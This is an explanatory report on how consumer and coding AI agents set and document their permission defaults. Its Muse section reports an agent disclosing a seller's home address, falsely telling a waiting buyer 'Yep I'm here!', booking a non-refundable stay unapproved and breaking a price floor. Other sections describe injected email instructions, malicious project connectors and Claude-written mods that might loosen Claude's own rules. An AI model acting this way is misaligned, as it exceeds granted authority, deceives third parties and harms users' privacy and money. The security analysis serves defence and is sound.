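OpenAI has since retired agent mode and loosened the chat mode. By August 2026, ChatGPT had four permission levels for connected apps: always ask, read without asking, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. The default is the third level, at which ChatGPT approves low-risk actions itself, while higher-risk ones "may require confirmation or be denied". The user, an administrator or the app's own policy can set a different level.

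OpenAI lists actions that can need additional review, including sending an email, editing a file, buying something and sharing sensitive personal information. Because the list says only that they "can" need it, a user can't tell beforehand whether a particular email will wait for approval. Anyone who wants the behaviour that Michael and Roesner saw in June can choose "Always ask". OpenAI doesn't offer the "Always allow" button for actions that require additional safety review, so users can't permanently approve those with one click.

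Anthropic went further in the same direction on 22 October 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Administrators of Enterprise accounts get an email before the change reaches them. Cowork sessions in the newer Claude in Chrome panel already used auto mode by default.

The change partly answers Michael and Roesner's complaint about the Claude chatbot. Anthropic now tells users that a model makes these decisions, but it is still unclear whether users can opt out for a single action. Anthropic also doesn't say in the announcement whether "Needs approval" will now produce a prompt every time, or whether users can withdraw folder access from an old Cowork session.

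Anthropic notes that its published figures for auto mode apply only to Claude Code. It says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it gave no error rates for email, calendars or documents. An email sent to the wrong client looks nothing like a dangerous command, and a reviewer would need to know something about the user's working relationships to catch it.

### Dots and Muse

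OpenAI and Meta both introduced agents in September 2026 that keep working while the user does something else. OpenAI's agents, called dots, have their own cloud computer and browser and can use more than 4,000 apps, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Meta's agent, Muse, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and has a browser that the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The table gives the defaults for individual users.

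| | Dots, September to December 2026 | Muse, October to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Uses the apps already linked to ChatGPT, within their permissions | Uses linked apps and asks before "some actions" |
| Sending | Built-in rules determine when to ask | Asks first, unless the user has given a lasting permission |
| Spending | Asks every time | Asks every time |
| Running unattended | Can research and take notes on its own initiative, but not send or change anything | Can review email on its own initiative; other actions follow the user's permissions |
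| Remembering | Keeps a memory that users can reset but not view or edit | Keeps a memory that users can view, edit and reset |

The clearest limit in the table applies to a dot's unprompted work. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's help pages from the end of September. A dot can look through connected sources without being asked, which OpenAI calls proactive research, but the tools it uses for this can't directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. Users can write custom rules that give a dot more freedom elsewhere, but those rules can't lift this restriction.

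Because a dot's proactive research is read-only, a hostile email it reads overnight can't make it reply. But the dot could copy the email's instructions into its private notes and read them later during assigned work, when it has more tools. Scheduled tasks follow different rules, so the read-only limit may not apply to them.

Dots also share their app permissions with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex. A user may have linked an inbox to ChatGPT months ago to ask occasional questions, and a dot can now read that inbox without being asked. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* advises people to review existing connections before they start. Disconnecting an app stops new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already saved. To remove one memory, the user has to reset the dot, which also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks.

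OpenAI and Meta are strictest about money. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released on 13 November for Pro subscribers in the US. The dot never receives the card number, and the user confirms each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. A dot can also make approved purchases with a card saved on a shop's website. Meta promises in *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) that purchases need approval every time, even if the user has given lasting permission for other tasks.

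For everything else, Muse starts on the looser of two settings. Starry Hope's *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026), a guide on a small independent site, shows both. Under the default, "Ask for some actions", Muse asks before doing anything in a linked app that may share the user's information or make important changes. In its browser, it asks when it may share information or when a site is unfamiliar. The stricter setting, "Always ask", requires approval before any action or website visit. However, when the guide's writer approved web access for a research task, one click covered every site Muse visited.

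Meta enforces these choices with a component called the Sentinel, which the agent can't override. SiliconANGLE reports that the Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises the action and prompts the user only if it finds none. A lasting permission counts as such a policy, so choosing "Always allow" prevents some later prompts.

Two other Muse defaults give Meta more access to user data. Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if the user signs up with an account in the same Accounts Centre. Meta also uses people's interactions with Muse to improve its AI models unless they turn this off. It excludes interactions that contain private messages and removes details such as names and phone numbers from the rest.

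### Access that users didn't expect

In November 2026, Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse (carried in The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d!*). Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had never connected to Muse. A colleague found that Muse's default setup on Android included permission to read notifications, which often show the text of incoming messages.

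Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Google made a similar point about Android notifications. Both companies may be right, but someone who allows access to notifications during setup may not realise that this exposes information from every app that sends them. Apple has since restricted this use of its accessibility tools and added separate permissions for agents.

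Another employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If the report is accurate, the approval rule for purchases failed at least once. Reuters couldn't establish whether messages that appeared to show other people's bank balances were real leaks or hallucinations. Meta said many were hallucinations.

### OpenClaw and workplace agents

Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to the journalist Katie Paul's report on the launch. OpenClaw connects a model to several messaging channels, and Barbaste and colleagues found that it, like some other agents, has no sandbox of its own.

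Muse isolates its agent in a virtual machine, a step OpenClaw leaves to its users, but that machine runs on Meta's computers. Meta's David Singleton has acknowledged that the company could technically look inside these machines, though its policies forbid it, and says a later version will use hardware designed to prevent this.

Workplace products tend to have stricter defaults. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* says that these agents ask before every write action in a connected app, such as sending, editing or deleting. An agent's builder can change this to "Never ask" or choose which actions need approval. In ordinary ChatGPT, members of a managed workspace don't get the permanent "Always allow" button that some personal users see. Dots are off by default for Enterprise customers.

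Workspace agents partly offset this caution by letting a builder set up a shared connection, so colleagues can run the agent without signing in. Someone without access to a folder might then reach it through the agent. OpenAI advises builders to use a service account, which belongs to no individual, and to limit its access to what the agent needs.

Approval has to come before the action in any of these products, because stopping an agent halfway may not work. Mistral tells users of Work that the stop button isn't guaranteed to stop an action, and that they should treat an action as done once it has reached the outside service.

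### How Muse gave out a home address

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's AI agent Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account. A buyer asked whether a keyboard was still available, and Muse replied at once that it was. It agreed a price and sent Robb's address.

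Several hours later the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and messaged to say so. Muse answered "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the sale. The family waited 20 minutes and left.

Robb found out late that night from a message Muse sent him. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes the message, which began "Bad news on the MX Keys Mini pickup" and suggested that Muse should stop claiming he was home when it couldn't check. Muse also wrote that it had never asked for consent. Muse's account, like the Replit agent's talk of panic, is weak evidence of the cause.

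Better evidence comes from an Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Robb, the seller, learned that Meta's agent, Muse, had disclosed his pickup address because he had granted it "always allow" permissions when he first let it use his Marketplace profile, which held the address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address.

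"Ask for some actions" should produce a prompt before Muse shares personal information, but Robb's earlier answer had switched off that prompt, so the starting setting was not the direct cause. The default that mattered was how much a single answer covered. According to Meta's help page, as quoted by Starry Hope, after "Always allow" Muse can take "this type of action" for that connector without asking again. If the type is sending a Marketplace message, the permission covers sending a home address as well as "still available". The Sentinel would have found a matching policy and let the message through, as Meta designed it to.

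Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. It also acknowledged a second error, in which Muse seemingly suggested that he would take $100 less than his minimum price for another item, but didn't comment further. In its November statement for UK users, Meta says that "each yes covers only what you approved". This limit wouldn't have helped Robb, because he misjudged what he had approved.

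Permissions couldn't have prevented everything that went wrong, because they control whether Muse may send a message but can't ensure that the message is true. The minimum price was only an instruction to the model, like the code freeze at Replit, and Muse didn't reliably follow it.

### One sale through Muse and through a dot

Suppose someone asks Muse to sell a lamp for at least $40 and arrange for the buyer to collect it. Facebook is already connected if the person's Muse and Facebook accounts are in the same Accounts Centre. On the default setting, Muse should ask before it posts the listing, because that counts as an important change, and again before it sends a buyer anything personal. Depending on the action, the user may be able to give approval once, for the whole task, or permanently.

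Approving each message separately would prevent a repeat of Robb's experience, but a sale can take a dozen messages, and the user handed it over to avoid writing them. "Allow for this task" would require fewer approvals and limit a mistake to one sale. But it could still let Muse send the address without asking, because the task includes arranging the collection.

If the seller uses a dot, a buyer who writes overnight may have to wait for a reply. If the marketplace sends its notifications to a linked inbox, the dot's proactive research can find and note the message but can't answer it. The dot can do more once the user has assigned it the sale. OpenAI gives sending a message and sharing sensitive personal information as examples of actions that can need additional review, so the user should get a prompt before the address goes out, or the dot may refuse to send it.

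That protection is less certain if the dot works through the marketplace's website, because OpenAI wrote those examples for connected apps. A user could add a custom rule that requires approval before the dot gives anyone an address. The firmest protection in both products, approval for every purchase, doesn't apply because the user is selling, even though an agent that accepts $10 for the lamp would lose its owner $30.

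### Why consumer assistants ask more, or less, than coding agents

The only reason for extra prompts that a vendor states directly is that some actions are hard to reverse. OpenAI says an action may need additional review when it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is difficult to undo. Much of an assistant's work fits that description, whereas a coding agent's edits are usually easy to reverse. This helps explain why OpenAI lets Codex change files in the workspace without asking but requires a fingerprint before a dot buys something.

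Another reason for caution is that most people with an email account have less practice than developers in judging what a permission covers. No vendor says this directly. Meta comes closest, writing that handing tasks to an agent is new for most people and "an act of trust". Robb's case suggests that experienced users can misjudge permissions too, since he reviews consumer technology for his work and still misunderstood the button.

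Anthropic describes auto mode as a balance between avoiding harmful actions and users' wish not to be interrupted. The pressure to interrupt less is probably stronger for a personal assistant than for a coding agent. A developer who approves ten commands still gets a program written, but someone who has to approve ten messages to a buyer saves little effort over typing them.

Competition probably adds to this, although the companies don't say so and this is an inference from the market. Muse had more than 10 million downloads within about two months, and around a quarter of the people who set up accounts were returning every day. A rival that asked twice as often would find it harder to keep such users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that companies already have reasons to build safe products, because they want consumers' trust and fear legal claims. But Muse's terms of service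 hold users responsible for what the agent does, which weakens the legal incentive.

Before Muse launched in the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority got Meta to make its terms fairer, and Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme with the data protection regulator, according to TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*.

Even when set to "Always ask", an agent asks only the account's owner for permission, not the other people in a conversation. The man who drove to Robb's building thought throughout that he was talking to Robb. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, points out in the Los Angeles Times that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, though they may never have agreed to it. Meta says that when information from outside sources is about people who don't use Muse, it doesn't link that information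 to any Meta account.

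## Who can change the defaults?

The developer, an employer's administrator, the vendor and files in the project can all change the settings a coding agent starts with. In Claude Code, an administrator's settings override everyone else's, and a project's settings override the developer's general preferences, although project settings can't turn on auto or full-access mode. Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor let people loosen the defaults unless an administrator prevents it. EU law will require secure default settings from December 2027, but official guidance on agents is voluntary.

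### How Claude Code chooses a starting mode

When a developer starts a session in a terminal, Claude Code first checks for a command-line flag that sets the permission mode. Without a flag, it uses the mode saved in a settings file, and if no file sets one, it uses the built-in default.

Several files can set the mode, so Anthropic ranks them. Managed settings come first, followed by the developer's private file for that project, the shared file that comes with the project, and the developer's file for all projects. If a developer has chosen Manual mode for all projects but a team's shared file sets plan mode, sessions in that project start in plan mode. The developer can restore Manual mode for that project through the private file, or for one session with a flag.

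Claude Code combines lists, however, so allow rules from every file apply, and a deny rule in any file overrides an allow rule in another. Mods are add-ons that can change how Claude Code handles an action. A mod can approve an action that a deny rule forbids if the machine has no managed settings and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan. In auto mode, the approved action also skips the reviewer model.

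According to Anthropic's changelog, mods that Claude writes have turned on without user confirmation in auto mode since 9 November 2026. It is unclear whether those mods can approve actions. If they can, then on a personal plan Claude could loosen its own rules.

### What a project's files can set

If a repository's settings file could switch off approval prompts, anyone who published a repository could choose the permissions for developers who downloaded it. Claude Code therefore ignores requests for auto or full-access mode in both of a project's settings files, including the "private" one, because a repository can contain a copy of that too.

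The rule for full-access mode arrived in version 2.1.257, which Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates*, dates to 1 September. Earlier in the year, a project could request full-access mode, but Claude Code showed a red warning with "No, exit" already selected, according to *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI.

When Claude Code ignores a project's request for a mode, it doesn't always keep the developer's own choice. As of September, if a project's file asked for auto mode, Claude Code used the built-in default instead of the mode in the developer's general settings, according to Anthropic. On Pro, Max and Team plans, the built-in default was auto mode, so a developer who had chosen Manual for all projects would apparently still have started in auto mode. A project that asked for full-access mode got Manual.

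A project can still set terminal sessions to start in accept-edits mode, which lets the agent change and delete files in the working folder without asking. Claude Code's VS Code extension never takes its starting mode from a project.

Anthropic has reduced what else a project can control. In August, it stopped projects from changing where Claude Code keeps its configuration and temporary files, and from turning on Remote Control, which lets a user operate a session from another device. In November, it stopped projects from turning auto mode's server-side check back on after a user had switched it off.

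### What happens when a user trusts a folder

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it applies most of the permissions in the project's files. If the user accepts, those files can add allow rules, grant access to more folders, and set environment variables. They can also define hooks and local connectors, which are programs that run with the user's full access. Deny rules apply even without trust, because they can only restrict the agent.

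In a Git repository, the answer covers the whole repository except any repositories nested inside it. Claude Code remembers the answer for that location, so the same approval would presumably cover settings that a colleague adds later.

Adversa tested what users learn from these dialogs in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and Copilot CLI. In all four, a malicious project could approve its own connector, which started as soon as the user accepted the dialog. The connector could then read private keys and other projects, whatever the model did. "Yes" was preselected in all four dialogs, so users could accept by pressing Enter.

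Gemini CLI's dialog warned that the project contained connectors and listed them by name. Cursor's dialog gave a warning without a list. Claude Code and Copilot CLI asked only whether the user trusted the folder. An older Claude Code dialog had warned about connectors and offered to open the project without them, but Anthropic removed that option in version 2.1.

Anthropic had already fixed three related flaws, disclosed between October 2025 and March 2026. One let a project's connectors start before the user had answered the dialog, another let a project redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker, and the third let a project skip the dialog. But Anthropic declined to treat Adversa's finding as a vulnerability. It considers accepting the dialog to be consent to the project's whole configuration, so whatever starts afterwards is working as designed.

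Adversa accepts that Anthropic can set the boundary there, but argues that users can't consent to something the dialog doesn't mention. After hearing from Anthropic, it checked the other three products and decided against reporting a shared convention to vendors one at a time. Adversa's Serge Malenkovich made the same point to SecurityWeek.

Developers' usual practice partly supports Anthropic's position. Someone who trusts a project usually runs its tests, which gives its code much the same access if there is no sandbox. But a developer may open an unfamiliar project to ask the agent whether it is safe to run. If a dialog starts the project's programs, they can do harm before the agent has read any of the code.

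By autumn 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a more informative dialog that lists the allow rules and extra folders a project would receive. When a user moves a running session into an untrusted folder, the dialog also lists hooks and helper commands.

Claude Code shows no dialog when a script runs it, because there may be nobody to answer. It then skips the project's allow rules but can still run some of the project's other content. Adversa showed that this could expose the secrets of an automated job that runs Claude Code on a stranger's pull request, and it advises companies not to run the agent that way on untrusted changes. Anthropic documents ways to exclude a project's settings, hooks and connectors from scripted runs, but users have to choose them.

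### What administrators can enforce

Controls for companies became more common in coding agents in the first half of 2026, according to Barbaste and colleagues. The table shows some of what administrators can enforce and what applies if they do nothing.

| Product | What an administrator can fix | What applies otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, autumn 2026 | Permission rules, available modes, sandbox, connectors and versions | Auto mode on most plans, no sandbox; developers can choose full-access mode |
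| Codex, May 2026 | Sandbox modes, web search and network addresses | Sandbox with no network; developers can choose full-access mode |
| Copilot cloud agent, April 2026 | Firewall and its allowlists | Firewall on; each repository's administrators can turn it off |
| Cursor, version 2.0, October 2025 | Whether the sandbox is available, and its Git and network access | Developers choose their own settings |

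Claude Code has permissive defaults, and so do Cursor's cloud agents, which start with open internet access. Copilot's cloud agent and Codex start with tighter limits, but a developer or repository administrator can remove those limits unless the company has prevented it.

**Claude Code** accepts managed settings from Anthropic's online console, a company's device-management software, or a file on each machine. Developers can't override these settings, but they can add their own allow rules unless the administrator blocks this with another setting. An administrator can also choose everyone's starting mode, but developers can still switch to auto mode or full-access mode unless the administrator disables that mode.

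If a company uses several sources of settings, Claude Code normally takes most settings from the highest-ranked source and ignores the other sources. For example, a security team might install a file on each laptop that stops Claude from reading a folder of secrets, while another team uses the online console only to set the preferred model. The console ranks higher, so Claude Code would normally ignore the security team's rule. It shows no warning, although its status screen lists the skipped source. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead, as Anthropic explains.

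Claude Code handles most broken policies safely. It won't start if a managed settings file isn't valid JSON. If a lock such as the ban on auto mode has an unreadable value, Claude Code applies the ban. But if the operating system blocks it from opening the file and there is no other policy, Claude Code starts without the file's restrictions. A simple mistake in file permissions could therefore disable a company's policy.

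No single source of settings covers every session. Settings on a laptop don't apply to cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, and settings from the online console don't apply to Cowork. Anthropic says settings installed through device management are harder for users to tamper with, and recommends adding console settings if developers also use cloud sessions. A developer with administrator rights on the laptop can still edit the settings installed there. None of these settings apply to another company's agent.

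Developers can also use managed settings on their own machines. Adversa recommends this as a defence against malicious projects, because no file in a repository can override these settings.

**Codex** separates ordinary configuration from requirements, which users can't override. OpenAI published examples from its own staff's setup. One allows only the read-only and workspace sandboxes, which rules out full-access mode. Another limits web search to OpenAI's stored index, and a third blocks a text-sharing site while automatically allowing a short list of addresses. The same rules cover Codex on the desktop, in the terminal and in code editors.

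**Copilot** has let organisation administrators set one firewall policy for all repositories since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*. They can also stop repository administrators from adding addresses. By default, all of these controls leave the decision to each repository, which GitHub says preserves existing behaviour.

Copilot's approval step for automated workflows is harder to enforce because repository administrators can turn it off. GitHub advises company owners to share their preferred setting with administrators in advance. Companies can also require a named team to approve any change to Copilot's configuration files, which would make it harder for an agent's pull request to loosen the rules for later sessions.

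**Cursor** gave Enterprise administrators team-wide control of its sandbox in October 2025, when the sandbox had no internet access by default. Cursor has since changed the default to allow its built-in list of sites, so a company that wants to block all internet access has to change the setting.

### How a vendor changes a default

A vendor can change a default in a new version of the software. Claude Code checks for updates shortly after it starts, so many users receive these changes without looking for them. Ishikawa counted 110 changes in three versions released on 31 August and 1 September, including 19 security changes and five that could break existing setups. One of the 110 changes added a prompt before Claude first reads a file outside the working folder in auto mode. Ishikawa warned that automated jobs that previously ran without interruption might now stop for approval.

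Updates can also make a default too strict. One version of Claude Code began applying rules against reading certain files to the text of shell commands as well, so a rule protecting a build folder could block the command that builds the project. Anthropic withdrew the change on 3 September, no more than two days after releasing it.

A vendor can also change a default without releasing a new version. Claude Code fetches feature flags, switches that Anthropic controls from its servers. In September, the built-in starting mode depended partly on whether Claude Code could fetch these flags. The privacy setting that turned off usage reporting also turned off the flags, so people who had used it started in Manual mode, where the agent asks for approval more often.

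Anthropic can also turn off auto mode from its servers, which makes new sessions start in Manual. This would let the company respond within hours if someone found a way to fool the reviewer. Two people with the same version and settings files can therefore start in different modes.

Companies have some control over when new defaults reach their users. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to require that Claude Code versions fall within a set range (Anthropic, 2026). Holding back an update gives them time to test a new default, but it also delays security fixes and can't prevent changes to anything that depends on Anthropic's servers.

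Enterprise customers often receive a changed default later than individuals, as they did with auto mode. When Anthropic moved people who had chosen one Claude model to its successor in November, the change was immediate on Pro and Max, but Team and Enterprise users had to wait until their organisation allowed the new model.

The likely reason is that a company has more to prepare. An administrator may need to check a new default against internal rules, write a policy or warn staff before thousands of developers receive it. GitHub similarly preserved existing behaviour when it added its firewall controls. The delay protects a company only if someone uses the time to decide whether to accept the change.

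### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act includes a binding rule on default settings. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or a network, wherever the maker is based. If the maker's risk assessment shows that the rule applies, the product must have a "secure by default configuration" and a way to return to its original state. A maker and a business customer can agree on something else for a tailor-made product.

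The act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The requirement for secure defaults applies from 11 December 2027, so it doesn't yet bind any of these products. After that date, a company that breaks it could be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

From that date, the act will probably cover agents that people install, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, along with the vendor's servers that those programs need to work. It is less likely to cover an agent that people use only through a website, because the act covers remote services only when they are part of a product. It also excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A product already on the market must meet the new requirements only if its maker substantially modifies it after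 the deadline. Coding agents change almost weekly, but not every update will count as a substantial modification.

The act doesn't list which settings are secure. A vendor could argue that a reviewer model makes a sandbox unnecessary, and a regulator could disagree. Compliance will depend partly on technical standards and the vendor's own risk assessment, so it is too early to say whether Claude Code's current defaults would comply.

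The act could also affect how vendors deliver changes, because makers will have to provide security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. Version 2.1.257 of Claude Code combined fixes for gaps in its permission rules with a new model and several changed defaults, so users couldn't install the fixes alone. After December 2027, a vendor that did this would have to show that separating them wasn't feasible.

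Government guidance is more specific about agents but doesn't bind vendors. The May 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners calls for isolation and human approval of high-impact actions. By default, Claude Code leaves isolation off and uses a model to evaluate many of those actions, which Anthropic is free to do because the guidance is voluntary. The 2023 "secure by default" guide is also voluntary. A customer can make either one binding by writing it into a supplier's contract.

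## How are the defaults documented, and does the documentation match the product?

The makers of Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot all publish their defaults, but users can easily find a page that is out of date or covers a different plan. Anthropic changed Claude Code's starting mode several times in autumn 2026, and in late November its announcement still listed the old mode for Enterprise customers. Cursor has acknowledged that two of its settings can confuse users. Developers also write their own security rules in an agent's instruction files, but few of the 870 rules in one study had a matching setting that could enforce them.

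### Where users learn of a default

Reference pages have the most detail, but they sometimes appear after the default has changed. Cursor made Auto-review its recommended default on 29 May 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), an automated log of documentation changes, dates the page explaining it to 23 June, 25 days later. Cursor revised its pages on agent security and the terminal at the same time, so anyone who read them between those dates probably read about the older modes.

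Notices inside the product also reach people who never open the documentation. Claude Code shows one the first time its built-in default starts a session in auto mode. In a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the session. In VS Code, it stays until the user dismisses it. Someone who misses the terminal notice can check the status bar, which shows the current mode.

Claude Code's settings files call Manual mode `default`, a name that can mislead because it dates from when Manual was the default. A developer who sets the starting mode to `default` gets Manual, while one who sets nothing usually gets auto. Anthropic changed the on-screen label to "Manual" in July (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*), and settings files now accept either name.

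Some vendors put a warning in the name of a risky option. In Codex, the flag for full-access mode is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, but Codex also accepts the shorter `--yolo`. Two Codex network settings that widen access also begin with "dangerously". Claude Code has `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, but users can start the same mode with `--permission-mode bypassPermissions`, which has no such warning. Cursor calls its equivalent "Run Everything", which describes the effect without calling it dangerous. A warning in a flag's name also does little for people who save the flag in a script and never type it again.

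Changelogs give the dates of changes, but important changes can be hard to spot. On 28 September, Anthropic announced in one line that interactive Claude Code sessions would start in auto mode on every plan and provider. The line appeared below 14 additions, including a new model and an option to show the time above each message.

Users also need to know what rules a reviewer model follows when it makes the decisions. OpenAI publishes the default policy for Codex's reviewer in its open-source repository, so anyone can read the rules and see when they change. Anthropic lists what Claude Code's reviewer blocks by default. Cursor names the models its reviewer uses, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Claude Haiku as a fallback, and explains that the reviewer can open files, such as a script that a command would run. But Cursor's page on run modes doesn't list the reviewer's built-in rules.

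### Six products compared on five questions

To rely on a default, a user needs to know what it is, when the description was correct, why the vendor chose it, what it doesn't protect against, and how to change it. The table applies these questions to four coding agents and two general-purpose products.

| Product | Default stated? | Dated? | Reason given? | Limits admitted? | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
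| Codex | Yes, with exact settings | No date on the main page | For some settings | Yes | A command or flag |
| Claude Code | Yes, for each kind of session | Version numbers for many changes | Yes, with test results | Yes | A keyboard shortcut, flag or settings file |
| Cursor | For run modes, but not for some extra protections | Short list of dated changes | Briefly | Yes | Settings menu |
| Copilot in VS Code | Yes | Dated posts for some changes | Partly | Yes | Choose another level, except in worktree sessions |
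| Claude apps | For "most" apps, without a list | Yes, 22 October 2026 | Briefly | Partly | Announcement gives steps only for Claude Code |
| ChatGPT's connected apps | Yes, but not exactly which actions need approval | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Choose "Always ask" |

Codex's default is the easiest to look up. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains what happens when a user runs `codex` in a folder with or without version control. It also lists the flags that produce the same behaviour, so a cautious user can set them explicitly instead of relying on a default that may change.

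However, the page has no date, and OpenAI warns that Codex may start in read-only mode "depending on your setup" but doesn't list the setups. A sample configuration labels one approval policy "Always ask for approval mode", although OpenAI explains elsewhere on the page that this policy lets known-safe read operations run without asking.

Vendors are fairly open about the limits of their safeguards. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises against using it in place of review for sensitive operations. Cursor warns that its reviewer can allow an action the user would have blocked. OpenAI notes that one of Codex's network checks reduces a known type of attack but doesn't eliminate it. Most of these warnings are on reference pages, so users who never open the documentation may not see them.

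The two general products leave users less certain of what will happen. Anthropic's August announcement about Claude Code now includes the October update on auto mode in "most Claude apps", but the update doesn't name the apps, and the article's instructions for switching modes are for Claude Code. OpenAI is similarly vague about which actions in ChatGPT's connected apps need approval. Even a clear label can be wrong. Michael and Roesner found that Claude created an email draft without asking when the setting was "Needs approval".

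### How one product can have several defaults

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic listed seven kinds of Claude Code session with their starting modes. Claude Code started in the mode given by the first matching entry, unless a flag or settings file had already set one. The table compares that list with the defaults in November.

| Session | 23 September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max or Team plan, in a terminal or VS Code | Auto | Auto |
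| Enterprise plan or API key, in a terminal or VS Code | Manual | Auto |
| Through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, in a terminal or VS Code | Manual | Auto, with a supported model |
| Feature flags turned off, in a terminal or VS Code | Manual | Auto |
| Script, or program built with Anthropic's Agent SDK | Manual | Manual |
| Auto mode disabled in a settings file | Manual | Manual |
| Organisation with the HIPAA configuration | Not listed separately | Manual |

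On 23 September, two developers at the same company could open the same version of Claude Code in a terminal and get different defaults, depending on how they accessed it. With a Team plan, an ordinary session started in auto mode, in which a reviewer model checked most commands. Through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, Claude Code asked the developer before running most commands.

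The default could also change between two sessions on the same machine without the user changing anything. Claude Code needed Anthropic's feature flags to choose auto mode, and they might not have arrived when someone first opened a newly installed or upgraded version. That session would start in Manual, and the next could start in auto.

The default also depended on the operating system and the model. The new default arrived in version 2.1.228 on macOS and Linux but in 2.1.233 on native Windows. Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* (2026) compared two models on one machine on 10 September and found that auto mode was available with Opus 4.8 but not with Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code starts in Manual if auto mode isn't available, so changing the model can also change who approves commands.

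*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) reports that auto mode is the starting mode on every plan. This differs from the September list, but both were correct when written. Soldani, who isn't affiliated with Anthropic, checked the handbook against Anthropic's documentation and Claude Code version 2.1.322 on 12 November.

According to Anthropic's changelog, the company made auto mode the default on 25 September for interactive sessions that used outside providers or had usage reporting turned off. Three days later, it extended the change to every plan and provider. On 29 September, it also made some unattended scripts start in auto mode, but it reversed that on 16 October.

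Even Anthropic's own accounts are slightly inconsistent. According to its reference page, the default changed for all plans in version 2.1.283. That was probably the 25 September release, since that release's notes reverse a change made in 2.1.282. But according to the changelog, Enterprise customers connecting directly to Anthropic didn't get the new default until 28 September, in a later release.

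Anthropic's August announcement is further out of date. In late November it still described auto mode as opt-in "for now" for Enterprise and API customers, though that had stopped being true about two months earlier. Anthropic edited the article in October to add the update about other Claude apps but left the older passage in place. An administrator who relied on that passage would have expected developers to start in Manual mode when most were starting in auto.

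Third-party guides are even harder to keep current. Soldani counted 41 pages added to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation and 29 removed between 23 August and 12 November, leaving 203. The handbook also lists 21 common claims about Claude Code that were wrong, incomplete or the opposite of the truth by November.

Some of Soldani's own advice was also wrong. The first edition stated that Claude Code could write only inside the project folder in Manual mode. In fact, it asks before its file tools write elsewhere, and a command the user approves can write anywhere the user can. The same edition included a sample file meant to keep passwords out of Git, but because of a formatting error it excluded nothing. Soldani corrected both mistakes and warns that an installed copy may not behave as the documentation says it should. The most reliable check is therefore the mode that Claude Code displays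 in the current session.

### Disputes over Cursor's settings

In the forum post *Run mode not respected*, Paul_Boudreaux complained that approving one command in Cursor 3.8.11, a version dated 18 June 2026, had changed the setting for all commands. The user had chosen Allowlist mode, in which Cursor asks before running anything the user hasn't listed. When the agent requested approval for a command, the prompt included an "Enable Auto-review" box that was already ticked. Clicking "Run" with the box ticked switched the user's global run mode to Auto-review, and the agent then ran further commands without asking.

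Cursor replied that the box was an "intentional nudge" to introduce Auto-review. It conceded that consent wasn't clear enough when the box was ticked in advance and one approval could change a global setting. It promised to share the feedback with its team but didn't announce a change. Users can untick the box, and Cursor will remember the choice, or they can stop the suggestion from appearing. Anyone whose mode has already changed can switch back in the settings.

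Cursor also argued that the change was low-risk because Auto-review automatically approves only low-risk commands. But the user had chosen fixed rules and got a model's judgement instead. Claude Code's approval prompts also promote auto mode, but the user has to select it as a separate option, and doing so changes only the current session.

An earlier dispute concerned Cursor's network setting. In the thread *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user of version 3.4.20, built on 15 May, reported that Cursor asked for permission to contact apache.org, even though the site was on Cursor's built-in list and the user had chosen to allow that list.

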